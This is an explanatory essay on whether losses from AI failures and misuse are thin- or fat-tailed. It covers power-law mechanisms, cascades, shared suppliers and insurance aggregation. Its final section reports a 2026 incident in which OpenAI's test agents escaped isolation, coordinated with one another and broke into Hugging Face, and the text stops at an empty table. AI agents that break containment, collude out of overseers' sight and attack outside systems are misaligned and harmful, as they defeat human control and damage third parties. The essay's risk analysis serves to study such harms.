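# Whether Harms Caused by AI Follow Thin-Tailed or Fat-Tailed Distributions

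## Thin tails, fat tails and the tail exponent

A loss distribution describes how often harmful events of each size occur. Insurers can estimate one for house fires or car accidents from decades of claims, but nobody has enough claims to do so for artificial intelligence (AI). The disputed part is the tail, which holds the largest events. The worst AI event might be a few times worse than a typical bad one, or it might be thousands of times worse.

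Most events on record so far are modest. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its customer service chatbot invented. A solar company in Minnesota sued Google over false claims in its AI search results that allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems that act with little human oversight, cites both cases.

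Human height has a thin tail, while town population and wealth have fat tails. Mark Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest, but New York has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest American town. Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that if two strangers have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if they have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it.

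### Three shapes

The exceedance probability, written P(X > x), is the chance that a loss X is larger than some amount x. It always falls as x grows, and the classes of distribution differ in how fast. Three forms matter most:

- Exponential: P(X > x) = e^(−x/m), where m is the mean loss.
- Lognormal: P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss.
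- Power law, or Pareto: P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^alpha, where x_min is the smallest loss that the formula covers.

A distribution is thin-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given value falls at least as fast as an exponential as that value grows, as it does for the normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for the lognormal. The term "fat-tailed" is narrower and covers only power laws. Usage varies between authors, and Taleb avoids the term "heavy tails".

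The exponential distribution lies on the border between thin and heavy tails, as a comparison of two chances shows: that of two separate losses above some size, and that of one loss above twice that size. Under a normal distribution, the two smaller losses are far more likely. Taleb gives about 1.8 in a million for two deviations of three standard deviations, against roughly one in a billion for a single deviation of six. Under an exponential distribution, the two chances are equal. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the single large loss is more likely, provided the size is large enough.

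The lognormal is hard to classify because, according to Taleb, it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very fat-tailed one when its variance is high.

### The tail exponent

The number alpha in the power law is the tail exponent. Each time the size of the loss doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of 2^alpha, however large the loss already is, so a smaller alpha means a fatter tail. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, therefore use a looser definition that requires only the tail to look like a power law: P(X > x) = L(x)/x^alpha, where L is a function that barely changes as x gets large.

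Two other conventions are common and cause confusion. Newman and many physicists quote the exponent of the probability density, which is alpha plus 1, so his exponent of 2.30 for the populations of US cities corresponds to an alpha of 1.30. Statisticians of extreme events quote a shape parameter, xi, which equals 1/alpha, so a xi of 0.5 corresponds to an alpha of 2.

Whether an exponent describes the density or the exceedance probability can determine whether the expected loss is finite. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a fire insurer with $2.5 million in monthly revenue and claims of about N million dollars once every N^1.5 months. The essay concludes that the insurer's expected profit is minus infinity, which follows if 1.5 is the density exponent, because alpha is then 0.5. But the essay's own figures (about $5 million once a year, about $25 million once a decade) fit an exceedance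 exponent of 1.5 much better. In that case, with a $1 million minimum claim, expected claims are $3 million a month, and the insurer loses half a million dollars a month on average.

Alpha also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. When alpha is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Between 1 and 2 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so sample averages converge slowly and erratically. Above 2 both are finite. When the mean is finite, it equals x_min × alpha/(alpha − 1), which rises steeply as alpha approaches 1, from twice the minimum at an alpha of 2 to three times at 1.5 and eleven times at 1.1.

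Chen and Wang explain why a model with an infinite mean can be useful even though the finite amount of money in the world puts a ceiling on losses. Any actual set of losses has a finite average, but that average keeps climbing as the record gets longer, because every so often a loss arrives that outweighs everything before it. A model with an infinite mean often describes such a record better than one with a finite mean. Chen and Wang collect estimates of alpha from fields other than AI: 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses.

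### Three distributions with the same mean

This comparison uses three loss distributions, each with a mean of $3 million: a power law with a minimum loss of $1 million and an alpha of 1.5, an exponential, and a lognormal with a median of $1 million.

| Chance that a loss exceeds | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 1 in 28 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 32 |
| $100 million | 3 in 10^15 | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 1,000 |
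| $1 billion | 2 in 10^145 | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

At $10 million the exponential and the power law are nearly the same, so a record of ordinary losses would hardly distinguish them. At $100 million the power law gives a chance of 1 in 1,000, while the exponential gives a negligible one. The lognormal stays close to the power law up to $100 million, then falls to a twentieth of the power law's chance at $1 billion. Distinguishing a lognormal from a power law therefore requires very large events, which a short record lacks.

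Newman's rule of thumb is that the largest of n losses is close to the size that any one loss has a 1/n chance of exceeding. For a million events, the largest loss is therefore about $41 million under the exponential distribution, or 14 times the mean, and about $10 billion under the power law, or more than 3,000 times the mean.

### Events, yearly totals and shared causes

The total loss in a year depends on the frequency of events and on their severity, meaning the size of the loss from each one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, to AI. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the total loss by time t is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one event. The paper's simplest illustration gives Z an exponential distribution,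 which keeps the algebra easy but assumes a thin tail before any data come in.

The chance of an extreme loss depends much less on how often events occur than on the shape of the severity distribution. At ten events a year, the power law in the table gives about a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 million event in any one year. Doubling the frequency to twenty events raises that chance to about 1 in 50, while replacing the power law with the exponential lowers it by a factor of more than 100 billion.

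Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025 an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. They also judge that the worst incidents became more severe over the same years, but they base this on a handful of lawsuits and the models' growing abilities, not on a fitted distribution.

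The measured tail also depends on what counts as one event. An event includes all losses from one failure or one act of misuse, however many people or firms it affects. If a faulty update to an AI model costs 10,000 firms $50,000 each, that is one event of $500 million. An analyst who recorded each firm's claim separately would have 10,000 identical small losses and find a very thin tail.

Correlation and fat tails are separate properties, though people confuse them. Losses are correlated when several victims lose at once from a shared cause. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms that rely on one software service. If one firm's AI agent disrupts the service, all the firms can lose income. Incidents arrive at random, and each has a fixed probability of causing the common loss. The losses are perfectly correlated, but they are not fat-tailed, because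 the common loss takes the same share of output whether one such incident happens or several. Conversely, the fortunes of two strangers are fat-tailed but independent.

Writers on AI often move from the claim that losses are correlated to the claim that they are fat-tailed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes how a small defect in a foundation model (a general model that many products use) can spread to all of those products, and then discusses tail risk. Trout and colleagues note that three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, and call this and similar dependencies textbook conditions for heavy-tailed losses. Concentration does make losses correlated, but a power law also requires the sizes of the failures to vary over many orders of magnitude. If three providers of similar size each had the same kind of outage, the losses would be large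 but similar in size.

### What counts as harm caused by AI

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents. It requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, but includes cases where AI was only one of several causes. It divides the ways AI leads to harm into intentional ones (systems built to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on systems) and unintentional ones (errors by the system, lapses by the people who supervise it, and damage that comes from using AI in a particular setting at all).

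When AI is only one cause of a harm, analysts must decide how much of the loss to attribute to it. Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-sponsored hackers had used ChatGPT to help with phishing, or tricking people into handing over passwords or access. If such an attack succeeds, an analyst could attribute the whole loss to AI, in which case AI losses would have the same kind of tail as cyber losses. The analyst could instead attribute only the extra damage that the chatbot made possible, but nobody can observe that directly.

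Some harms have no event to measure, so a tail exponent for them would mean nothing. Hoffmann gives AI's energy use and how overreliance on AI affects learning as examples. Some harms also have no natural unit, such as reputational harm and harm to human rights. Both are among the seven types of harm that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recognises, as restated in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*.

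Where units exist, the choice among them can change the answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. An event can come close to one threshold and remain far from the other. The CrowdStrike software outage of 2024 cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars, according to estimates that Trout and colleagues cite, but caused nothing close to a million deaths. The tail exponent can also depend on the unit. If the dollar cost of an event grows as the square of the number of people affected, alpha for dollars is half of alpha for people. An alpha of 1.5 for people then becomes 0.75 for dollars, so the mean number of people affected is finite but the mean dollar cost is infinite.

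The type of harm also matters, because misuse and accidents may well have different tail exponents. If they do, a single curve fitted to both would describe a mixture whose proportions change over time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies reported incidents, finds that the share of intentional ones rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

### What depends on the answer, and who holds which view

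If the tail is thin, past averages are a fair guide to future losses, and engineers who fix the frequent small failures remove most of the harm. Eliminating the smallest 95 per cent of events removes about 80 per cent of the total loss under an exponential distribution, 63 per cent under a power law with an alpha of 1.5, and almost nothing under a power law with an alpha below 1. Whether insurers can pool AI losses also depends on the tail, because pooling requires large totals to come from many events instead of one.

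Some researchers hold that AI losses are fat-tailed or will become so. Trout and colleagues forecast that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed unless much effort goes into controlling the worst cases. Perrier's theoretical paper *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyses conditions under which sudden jumps in the behaviour of AI systems go with heavy-tailed outcomes. It also distinguishes these outcomes from AI scaling laws, in which a model's test error falls as a power of its size and computing budget. A power-law relation between two quantities does not imply a power-law distribution of damage.

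Others regard AI as an ordinary technology whose harms people can contain. The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay, they argue that probabilities for AI risk lack the actuarial basis that insurance prices have, and they would rather spend on monitoring and resilience. They also expect AI to spread slowly and control to be enough to limit the risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both claims. Slow adoption and working controls would both limit the size of the largest events, though this is an inference from their position, since neither claim is about a tail exponent.

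A more cautious group holds that the data cannot yet show whether AI harms are fat-tailed. Even for cyber losses, which have a much longer record, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) concludes that a proper test of the power law on the largest events would need many more cases than the literature contains. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, considers losses ranging from minor customer disputes to billion-dollar payment failures. It checks this range against events in neighbouring fields and does not estimate claim rates for the agents themselves. A range that wide is compatible with a power law but does not establish one. The numbers of sightings of North American bird species span five orders of magnitude, and Newman thinks they are probably lognormal.

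Many of the harms that worry Carpenter and colleagues have never happened, and analysts have not yet imagined some of them, so even a long and careful record of past losses would leave out part of the tail. Much of the argument therefore concerns the mechanisms that would make one AI failure thousands of times larger than another.

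## Processes that produce power-law losses

Several explanations of power laws use the same algebra. They start with a quantity y, such as the time before anyone notices a failure, whose long values are exponentially rare, so that P(Y > y) = e^(−ay). The loss x grows exponentially with y, so that x = e^(by). The probability that the loss exceeds x is then x^(−a/b), a power law with an alpha of a/b. Newman calls this a combination of exponentials. The review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that exponential relationships arise easily in random processes. The argument therefore produces a fat tail without assuming one.

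### Growth that stops at a random time

*From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) applies this algebra to anything that grows exponentially until a random event stops it. Suppose that damage starts at x₀ and grows at rate μ, and that someone stops it at a constant rate ν, so the chance of a stop in the next minute is the same however long the damage has been growing.

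- The chance that the damage is still growing after time t is e^(−νt).
- The damage exceeds x only if it grows for longer than ln(x/x₀)/μ.
- Therefore P(X > x) = e^(−ν ln(x/x₀)/μ) = (x₀/x)^(ν/μ), and alpha = ν/μ, the stopping rate divided by the growth rate.

If a fault's damage doubles every two hours, its growth rate μ is about 0.35 per hour. If detection takes four hours on average, the detection rate ν is 0.25 per hour and alpha is 0.72. If detection takes one hour on average, ν is 1 and alpha is 2.9. The damage exceeds 1,000 times its starting size, about ten doublings, in 1 case in 146 with the slower detection and 1 in 450 million with the faster. Alpha equals 1.44 times the doubling time divided by the average detection time, so only the ratio of the two times matters. In this example, the mean loss is infinite if detection takes about 2.9 hours or more on average.

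Real damage grows unevenly. When growth fluctuates at random, Reed and Hughes find that alpha is the positive solution s of ½σ²s² + (μ − ½σ²)s − ν = 0, where σ is the size of the fluctuations. Without fluctuations, alpha is again ν/μ. Fluctuations move alpha towards 1 but never past it. If σ is 1, so that the logarithm of the damage has a standard deviation of 1 after an hour, the alpha of 2.9 falls to 1.6 and the alpha of 0.72 rises to 0.88. Erratic growth therefore makes the tail of losses from a well-monitored system considerably fatter, though the mean stays finite as long as ν is larger than μ.

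The stopping rate only has to become constant eventually. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) explains how case counts vary across counties by random growth since each county's outbreak began, and needs only the tail of the distribution of outbreak ages to be exponential. The stopping time does have to vary, because randomly fluctuating growth observed at one fixed time produces a lognormal distribution. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) shows that random stopping produces power-law tails under quite general conditions, even when growth in one period depends on growth in the last. A hard deadline removes the power-law tail. If an operator resets the system every 24 hours, the fault in the example can double at most 12 times, so its damage cannot exceed 4,096 times the starting amount.

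Growth also has to be exponential. If damage accumulates at a steady rate, random stopping gives an exponential distribution of losses, which is thin-tailed. Reed and Hughes find that the size of a population whose members multiply and die at random has a power-law tail when births outpace deaths. When births and deaths balance, the tail falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential.

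Losses that grow steadily until a failure is detected can still have a fat tail if some failures are far harder to detect than others. Newman shows that the reciprocal of a quantity has a power-law tail with an alpha of 1 if the quantity can come arbitrarily close to zero with reasonable probability. The average delay before detection is the reciprocal of the detection rate. So if detection rates range down to nearly zero, both the delays and the losses have an alpha of 1.

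### Cascades of failures

In a cascade, each failure can trigger others. The most important quantity is the ratio, the average number of new failures that each failure triggers. *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (2018) derives a mean cascade size of 1/(1 − ratio), which is 10 failures at a ratio of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At a ratio of exactly 1, the mean is infinite and the chance that a cascade reaches n failures falls as n^(−1/2), a power law with an alpha of 0.5.

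This exponent comes from a random walk that tracks the number of failures whose consequences have yet to play out. Each step removes one failure from the count and adds the failures it triggers. At a ratio of 1, the count drifts neither up nor down, and the cascade ends when the count reaches zero. Newman derives the distribution of the time such a walk takes to first return to zero, and its density exponent of 3/2 corresponds to an alpha of 0.5. The calculation doesn't depend on the kind of failure, so very different cascades have the same exponent. *Mean-field avalanche size exponent for sandpiles on Galton-Watson trees* (2018) proves that, in sandpile models on random trees, the chance of an avalanche larger than t is at most a constant times t^(−1/2).

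When each failure triggers fewer than one other on average (a ratio below 1), the power law holds only up to a cutoff, beyond which the probability of a larger cascade falls exponentially. According to *Avalanches in the Relaxation Dynamics of Electron Glasses* (2018), the cutoff grows as the mean square of the number of failures each one triggers, divided by (1 − ratio)², which makes it of order 100 failures at a ratio of 0.9. *Self-organized branching processes* gives an exact formula for the case where each failure triggers two others with probability p and none otherwise. The ratio is then 2p and the cutoff is −2/ln[4p(1 − p)], or about 200 failures at a ratio of 0.9 and 20,000 at 0.99.

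The cutoff hardly changes how often small cascades occur. Under the two-or-none rule, about 8 per cent of cascades exceed 100 failures at a ratio of 1, and about 2 per cent do at 0.9. For 10,000 failures, the figures are 0.8 per cent and practically zero. An observer who has seen only moderate cascades may therefore be unable to tell whether a cutoff exists. *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (2019), a paper on earthquakes that trigger others, finds that the distribution at a ratio of 0.99 is indistinguishable from a power law within the observed range.

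A low ratio does not guarantee a thin tail, because the ratio is an average. The same paper finds that if the number of failures that one failure triggers is fat-tailed, a second power law replaces the exponential cutoff, with the same alpha as the number triggered. A supplier whose outage stops thousands of customers at once can produce this result even if most failures trigger no others.

A single ratio is too crude when the parts of a system differ in how many others they affect. *Sandpile Economics* (2026) models shocks that pass between sectors of an economy, using a matrix of the knock-on failures each sector is expected to cause in each of the others. The matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, replaces the ratio. In this model a sector can fail only once per cascade, so the branches never loop back, and the alpha of 0.5 depends on this. *Scale Invariant Avalanches*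 (2011) explains that cascades on a real lattice have this exponent only above four dimensions, and two- and three-dimensional systems have smaller ones.

### Repeated multiplication

Some losses are products of several factors. The cost of a data breach is roughly the number of systems reached times the records in each system times the cost per record. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, so a product of many independent factors is approximately lognormal. Newman calculates that if 100 factors each vary up or down by a factor of about 2.7, their product looks like a power law over more than four orders of magnitude.

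Adding a minimum value can turn a process that produces a lognormal into one that produces a true power law. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, by Mitzenmacher, gives an example that goes back to the economist David Champernowne. In each period, a person's income doubles with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3, but it never falls below a minimum m. Once the distribution has settled, the number of people moving up from each income level must equal the number moving down to it from the next level. Since halving is twice as likely as doubling, each level must hold half as many people as the level below. The chance of an income of at least x is therefore m/x, which is a power law with an alpha of 1. Without the minimum, the same steps give a lognormal that keeps spreading out.

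The odds of moving up or down set alpha. If income doubles with probability 1/4 and halves with probability 3/4, each level holds a third as many people as the one below, and alpha is 1.58. In the general rule, which Gabaix (2009) calls Champernowne's equation in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, alpha is the number for which the average of (growth factor)^alpha equals 1. Adding a small random amount in every period has the same effect as a rigid floor, and the form of the floor typically does not affect alpha. Resets at random moments also produce a power law, because the quantity then has a random age whenever it is observed, as in stopped growth.

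The lognormal version usually seems to describe losses from single events better, since one event involves a limited number of multiplications and ends before reaching an equilibrium. The version with a floor suits quantities that fluctuate for decades, such as firm sizes.

### Losses that inherit their shape from exposure

Firm sizes matter because losses can be fat-tailed simply because the sizes of the things at risk are. Suppose a failure costs a firm between 1 and 5 per cent of its revenue. The loss is then certain to exceed x if the firm's revenue is above 100x, and cannot exceed x if its revenue is below 20x. The chances of exceeding these two revenues both fall as x^(−alpha), where alpha is the tail exponent of revenues, so the chance of a loss above x does too. According to Gabaix, a sum or product of independent quantities has the smallest alpha among its parts, and raising a quantity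 to the power a divides its alpha by a.

Many exposures have very fat tails. Gabaix finds an exponent of 1.005 for the populations of 135 American metropolitan areas, and *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) lists firm sizes among the many quantities with an exponent close to 1. Numbers of users or links tend to become fat-tailed when newcomers prefer what is already popular. Mitzenmacher describes a model of the web in which each new page links to one existing page, chosen uniformly at random with probability q and otherwise in proportion to the links that pages already have. The number of links per page then has an alpha of 1/(1 − q), which is 2 when q is 1/2 and approaches 1 as q approaches 0.

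Losses have the same tail exponent, alpha, as exposure only if incidents are equally likely at firms of every size. If the likelihood of an incident is proportional to firm size, alpha falls by one, because the largest firms have more incidents and lose more in each. For example, an alpha of 2.2 for exposure becomes 1.2 for losses. The number of firms is also finite, so the size of the largest firm limits how large a loss can be.

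### Self-organised criticality

A cascade follows a power law over a long range only if its branching ratio is very close to 1. According to the survey *Complex Systems* (2011), natural systems will not normally be so finely tuned. But Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987 that some systems drive themselves to this critical point wherever they start, a process they called self-organised criticality.

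Newman explains the idea with a model of forest fires. Trees appear at random on the squares of a grid, and lightning occasionally strikes a square and burns every tree connected to it. When trees are sparse, fires stay small. Once trees cover about 59 per cent of the squares, a connected cluster spans the whole grid, and the next strike on that cluster burns it down and thins the forest again. The density stays near this threshold without anyone setting it there. Fire sizes follow a power law with an alpha of about 0.19, up to a cutoff set by the size of the grid.

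Alpha here depends on the geometry and the rules of spreading, not on the size of the initial trigger. The process breaks down mainly through dissipation, in which some of the load is lost at each step instead of passing to the neighbours. The system then settles below the critical point and the cutoff returns, as the model in *Self-organized branching processes* shows. Newman doubts that self-organised criticality is the universal law some enthusiasts have claimed, but considers it a powerful idea for some systems.

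### Designs optimised against expected shocks

Careful design can also produce power laws. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a forester who plants a 32-by-32 grid and leaves some squares empty as firebreaks. The forester knows where sparks tend to land and wants the most timber left standing on average. Since firebreaks use up land, the best plan puts many where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Most fires are therefore small, but occasionally a spark lands in a large, thinly protected block and starts a large fire.

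A simplified calculation gives the exponent. Suppose sparks land with density p per unit of area, and the forester divides the land there into blocks of area s. A spark burns one block, so the expected loss per unit of area is p × s. The share of land lost to firebreaks is proportional to a block's perimeter divided by its area, or s^(−1/2). The total loss is smallest when s is proportional to p^(−2/3). If sparks follow a normal distribution around a point in the plane, the chance that a spark lands where the density is below p is proportional to p. The chance of a fire larger than s is then proportional to s^(−3/2), so alpha is 1.5, even though the distribution of sparks has a very thin tail.

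Carlson and Doyle find power-law tails for a broad class of spark distributions, but not when sparks are equally likely everywhere, because the best blocks are then all the same size. Optimised forests lose less on average than random ones, but they are fragile in specific ways. One tree planted by mistake in a firebreak lets the fire into the next block. If the forester designs for sparks in one region and sparks start to land everywhere, larger fires become more likely than smaller ones.

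*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle's generalised model yields a power law only because they put at least two other power laws into it. Newman answers a similar complaint about reciprocals by arguing that turning a fixed power-law relation between two quantities into a power-law probability distribution is still a real result. The only power-law input in the calculation above is the geometric relation between perimeter and area.

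### Processes that make tails thin

Sums of many independent small losses have thin tails. If 10,000 customers each suffer an independent, exponentially distributed loss averaging $1,000, the total averages $10 million with a standard deviation of $100,000, and the chance that it exceeds $10.5 million is less than one in a million. This result does not hold if one cause hits all the customers together. It also does not hold if the individual losses are fat-tailed, because the largest loss then dominates the sum.

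Limits on exposure truncate the tail. With an alpha of 0.72, as in the example of slow detection, the mean loss is infinite. If a payment system caps each loss at 1,000 times the minimum, the mean falls to about 22 times the minimum. A cap at a million times the minimum gives a mean of about 166 times the minimum, so a high cap helps much less than a low one. The cap also has to apply to the whole event, because a cap per account does little if one error can reach every account.

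Compartments limit losses in the way equal blocks limit fires in Carlson and Doyle's forest model, where no fire can be larger than one block. They stop protecting if a barrier has a flaw or if a single cause starts failures in many compartments at once.

A response that strengthens with damage can thin the tail even when growth is exponential. If the stopping rate ν(u) depends on the current damage u, the chance of exceeding x is P(X > x) = exp(−∫ ν(u)/(μu) du), where the integral runs from the starting damage to x. The table applies this formula to the fault that doubles every two hours, with a stopping rate that starts at 0.25 per hour in each row.

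| Stopping rate as damage grows | Shape of the tail | Chance of exceeding 10 times the start | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays constant | Power law, alpha 0.72 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 146 |
| Rises with the logarithm of damage | Similar to a lognormal | 1 in 36 | 1 in 4 billion |
| Rises in proportion to damage | Exponential | 1 in 660 | 1 in 10^313 |

The stopping rate can also fall as the damage grows, if a failure disables the monitoring that would detect it. The tail is then fatter than a power law. If the rate falls in inverse proportion to the damage, 49 per cent of such faults continue until nothing is left to damage.

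### Why a fitted curve does not identify its cause

Different processes can produce the same exponent. An alpha of 1 fits a fault whose losses keep doubling until people detect it, after 1.44 doubling times on average. It also fits Champernowne's model of incomes that double or halve, and losses proportional to firm size. The remedies depend on the process. Faster detection raises alpha for the fault but does not change the distribution of firm sizes, and a limit on the loss per customer would help more there. In a cascade, reducing knock-on failures lowers the loss size at which the power law cuts off, but leaves the exponent below that size unchanged.

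Researchers have long disagreed about why word frequencies follow a power law. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot derived the law by assuming that language conveys the most information for the least effort, while Herbert Simon assumed that writers reuse words in proportion to how often they have already used them. The two argued heatedly in print. The psychologist George Miller showed that a monkey typing at random would produce the same law without either assumption. Mitzenmacher takes this as a warning that a compelling mechanism does not rule out simpler ones, and *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) likewise recommends checking simple explanations before elaborate ones.

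Even a correct prediction of the exponent is weak evidence that a model describes the right process. In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule modelled how plant genera gain species, with larger genera gaining them faster. His model gives an alpha of about 1.5 for the sizes of genera, and the observed value is 1.5 ± 0.1. Newman thinks the agreement is probably a coincidence, because the model leaves out extinction. Reed and Hughes explain the sizes of genera with a model that includes extinction.

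Gabaix values explanations that do not depend on fine details because they can account for the same exponent in many settings. This also makes the exponent a poor guide to the details of any one case. Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter go further, arguing that researchers almost always know too little about the mechanism behind a reported power law for it to be scientifically useful (article quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws*).

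Evidence about the inputs can distinguish between processes that produce the same curve. Newman tested Miller's typing-monkey argument against *Moby Dick* and found that the novel's word lengths do not follow the exponential distribution the argument requires. The equivalent check for losses would compare the size of each loss with the duration of the failure and the size of the firm. If stopped growth produced the losses, the logarithm of the loss should rise with duration. If the fat tail instead comes from differences in exposure, dividing each loss by firm size should remove most of it.

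## Which of these processes operate in AI failures and misuse

Most AI harms on record affect one person or one firm at a time, much as a car crash usually harms only a few people. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* lists accusations that chatbots encouraged suicides and murders, and an AI agent that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders.

The cost of a single error varies widely because some victims have far more to lose than others. Air Canada had to pay one passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that is suing Google, puts its lost sales for 2024 at $25 million, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Both errors were false statements generated by a model, but the loss that Wolf River alleges is tens of thousands of times the passenger's. The distribution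 of such losses takes its shape from the distribution of exposure, which here is the amount of business at stake. Hoffmann's study for CSET also suggests that the model matters less than its setting, since harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability and many cases involve simple, single-purpose systems.

### One defect in many copies

Every copy of a model has the same defects, so one error can repeat across all its users. IT-Online, summarising a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, notes that even a small error rate can quickly produce many serious problems once AI is part of everyday business. Allianz is tracking claims over accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and over companies' misleading statements about AI. It thinks these cases could easily cost insurers about $100 million in total.

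The number of people a defect harms depends on how easily victims recognise it. Suppose each harm has a probability q of exposing the defect, and the developer then fixes it at once. The chance that the defect harms more than n people is (1 − q)^n, so the distribution is thin-tailed, and the average number of victims is 1/q. If q is 1 per cent, the average is 100 victims and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The error rate and the number of users affect how quickly victims accumulate, but not how many there are.

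The tail becomes fat if some defects are almost invisible. If q, the chance that each victim's case exposes the defect, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of more than n victims is 1/(n + 1), a power law with an alpha of 1. Brake failures are conspicuous and investigators look for their cause, but a system that offers some loan applicants slightly worse terms may never prompt a complaint. *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, a Russian-language report by Леви, describes a study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, based on 50 expert interviews, which warns that faulty services can keep running while the harm surfaces at different companies as complaints and lawsuits. Defects in vehicles therefore probably have a thinner tail than defects in advice or decisions, although one crash does far more harm than one piece of bad advice.

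The discussion above treats the harms from one defect as a single event. Insurance policies have aggregation clauses for a similar purpose, which determine whether related losses count as one claim, with one deductible and one limit. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify the "unifying factor" that losses must share. Choosing this factor is difficult because a cause can be defined broadly or narrowly. If the factor is a model's tendency to make things up, all its fabrications form one event that never ends, but if it is a single answer, hardly any event is large. A workable rule is to group the losses that one correction, such as withdrawing an update or recalling a vehicle, would have prevented. Under this rule, a hundred crashes from one braking fault are one event, while the Air Canada and Wolf River cases are two.

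### Failures at shared suppliers

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI could cause many losses at once from one shared cause, which insurers call accumulation, across several lines of insurance. The most obvious shared cause is a failure at one of the three providers that, by Trout and colleagues' figures, together account for over 80 per cent of deployments. Buying from several vendors offers limited protection because, according to the Zurich study, their services make similar errors if they use the same underlying model, similar data or similar decision rules. Allianz adds that many systems share cloud infrastructure and data centres.

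Losses can also accumulate without any technical failure. Copyright holders and others had filed well over 100 intellectual property lawsuits against AI developers by mid-2026, according to IT-Online, and a ruling on one legal question could affect many of them. A single faulty model could also lead to claims under several kinds of insurance, including product liability, cyber and crime.

Concentration by itself does not produce a power law, but the way suppliers are layered could make the sizes of their failures vary enough for one. A company's own chatbot serves one firm, a software vendor may serve hundreds, and a model provider may serve hundreds of thousands. Suppose that each step up this hierarchy has a tenth as many suppliers, each with ten times as many customers. Alpha then depends on how reliable the larger suppliers are:

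- If suppliers of every size fail equally often, failures that hit ten times as many customers are a tenth as common, and alpha is 1.
- If suppliers become ten times as reliable at each step up, alpha is 2.
- If larger suppliers fail more often than smaller ones, alpha is below 1.

In all three cases, the power law ends at the size of the largest provider's customer base. Near that limit, failures at the three big providers would form a cluster instead of a smoothly declining tail. Large providers can afford better engineering, but they also change their models often. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) raises the related possibility that AI might make fewer errors than people do, yet cause larger accidents where it underpins interconnected systems.

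The economic response could add to the largest losses. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage erases several trillion dollars of economic output, because it sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Such amplification would fatten the tail because it multiplies only the largest losses. The figures are hypothetical, and the lead author's company sells AI insurance. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to promote new products.

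### Spread between agents: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. The table combines this account with OpenAI's technical report.

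| Date (2026) | Spread | Containment |
| --- | --- | --- |
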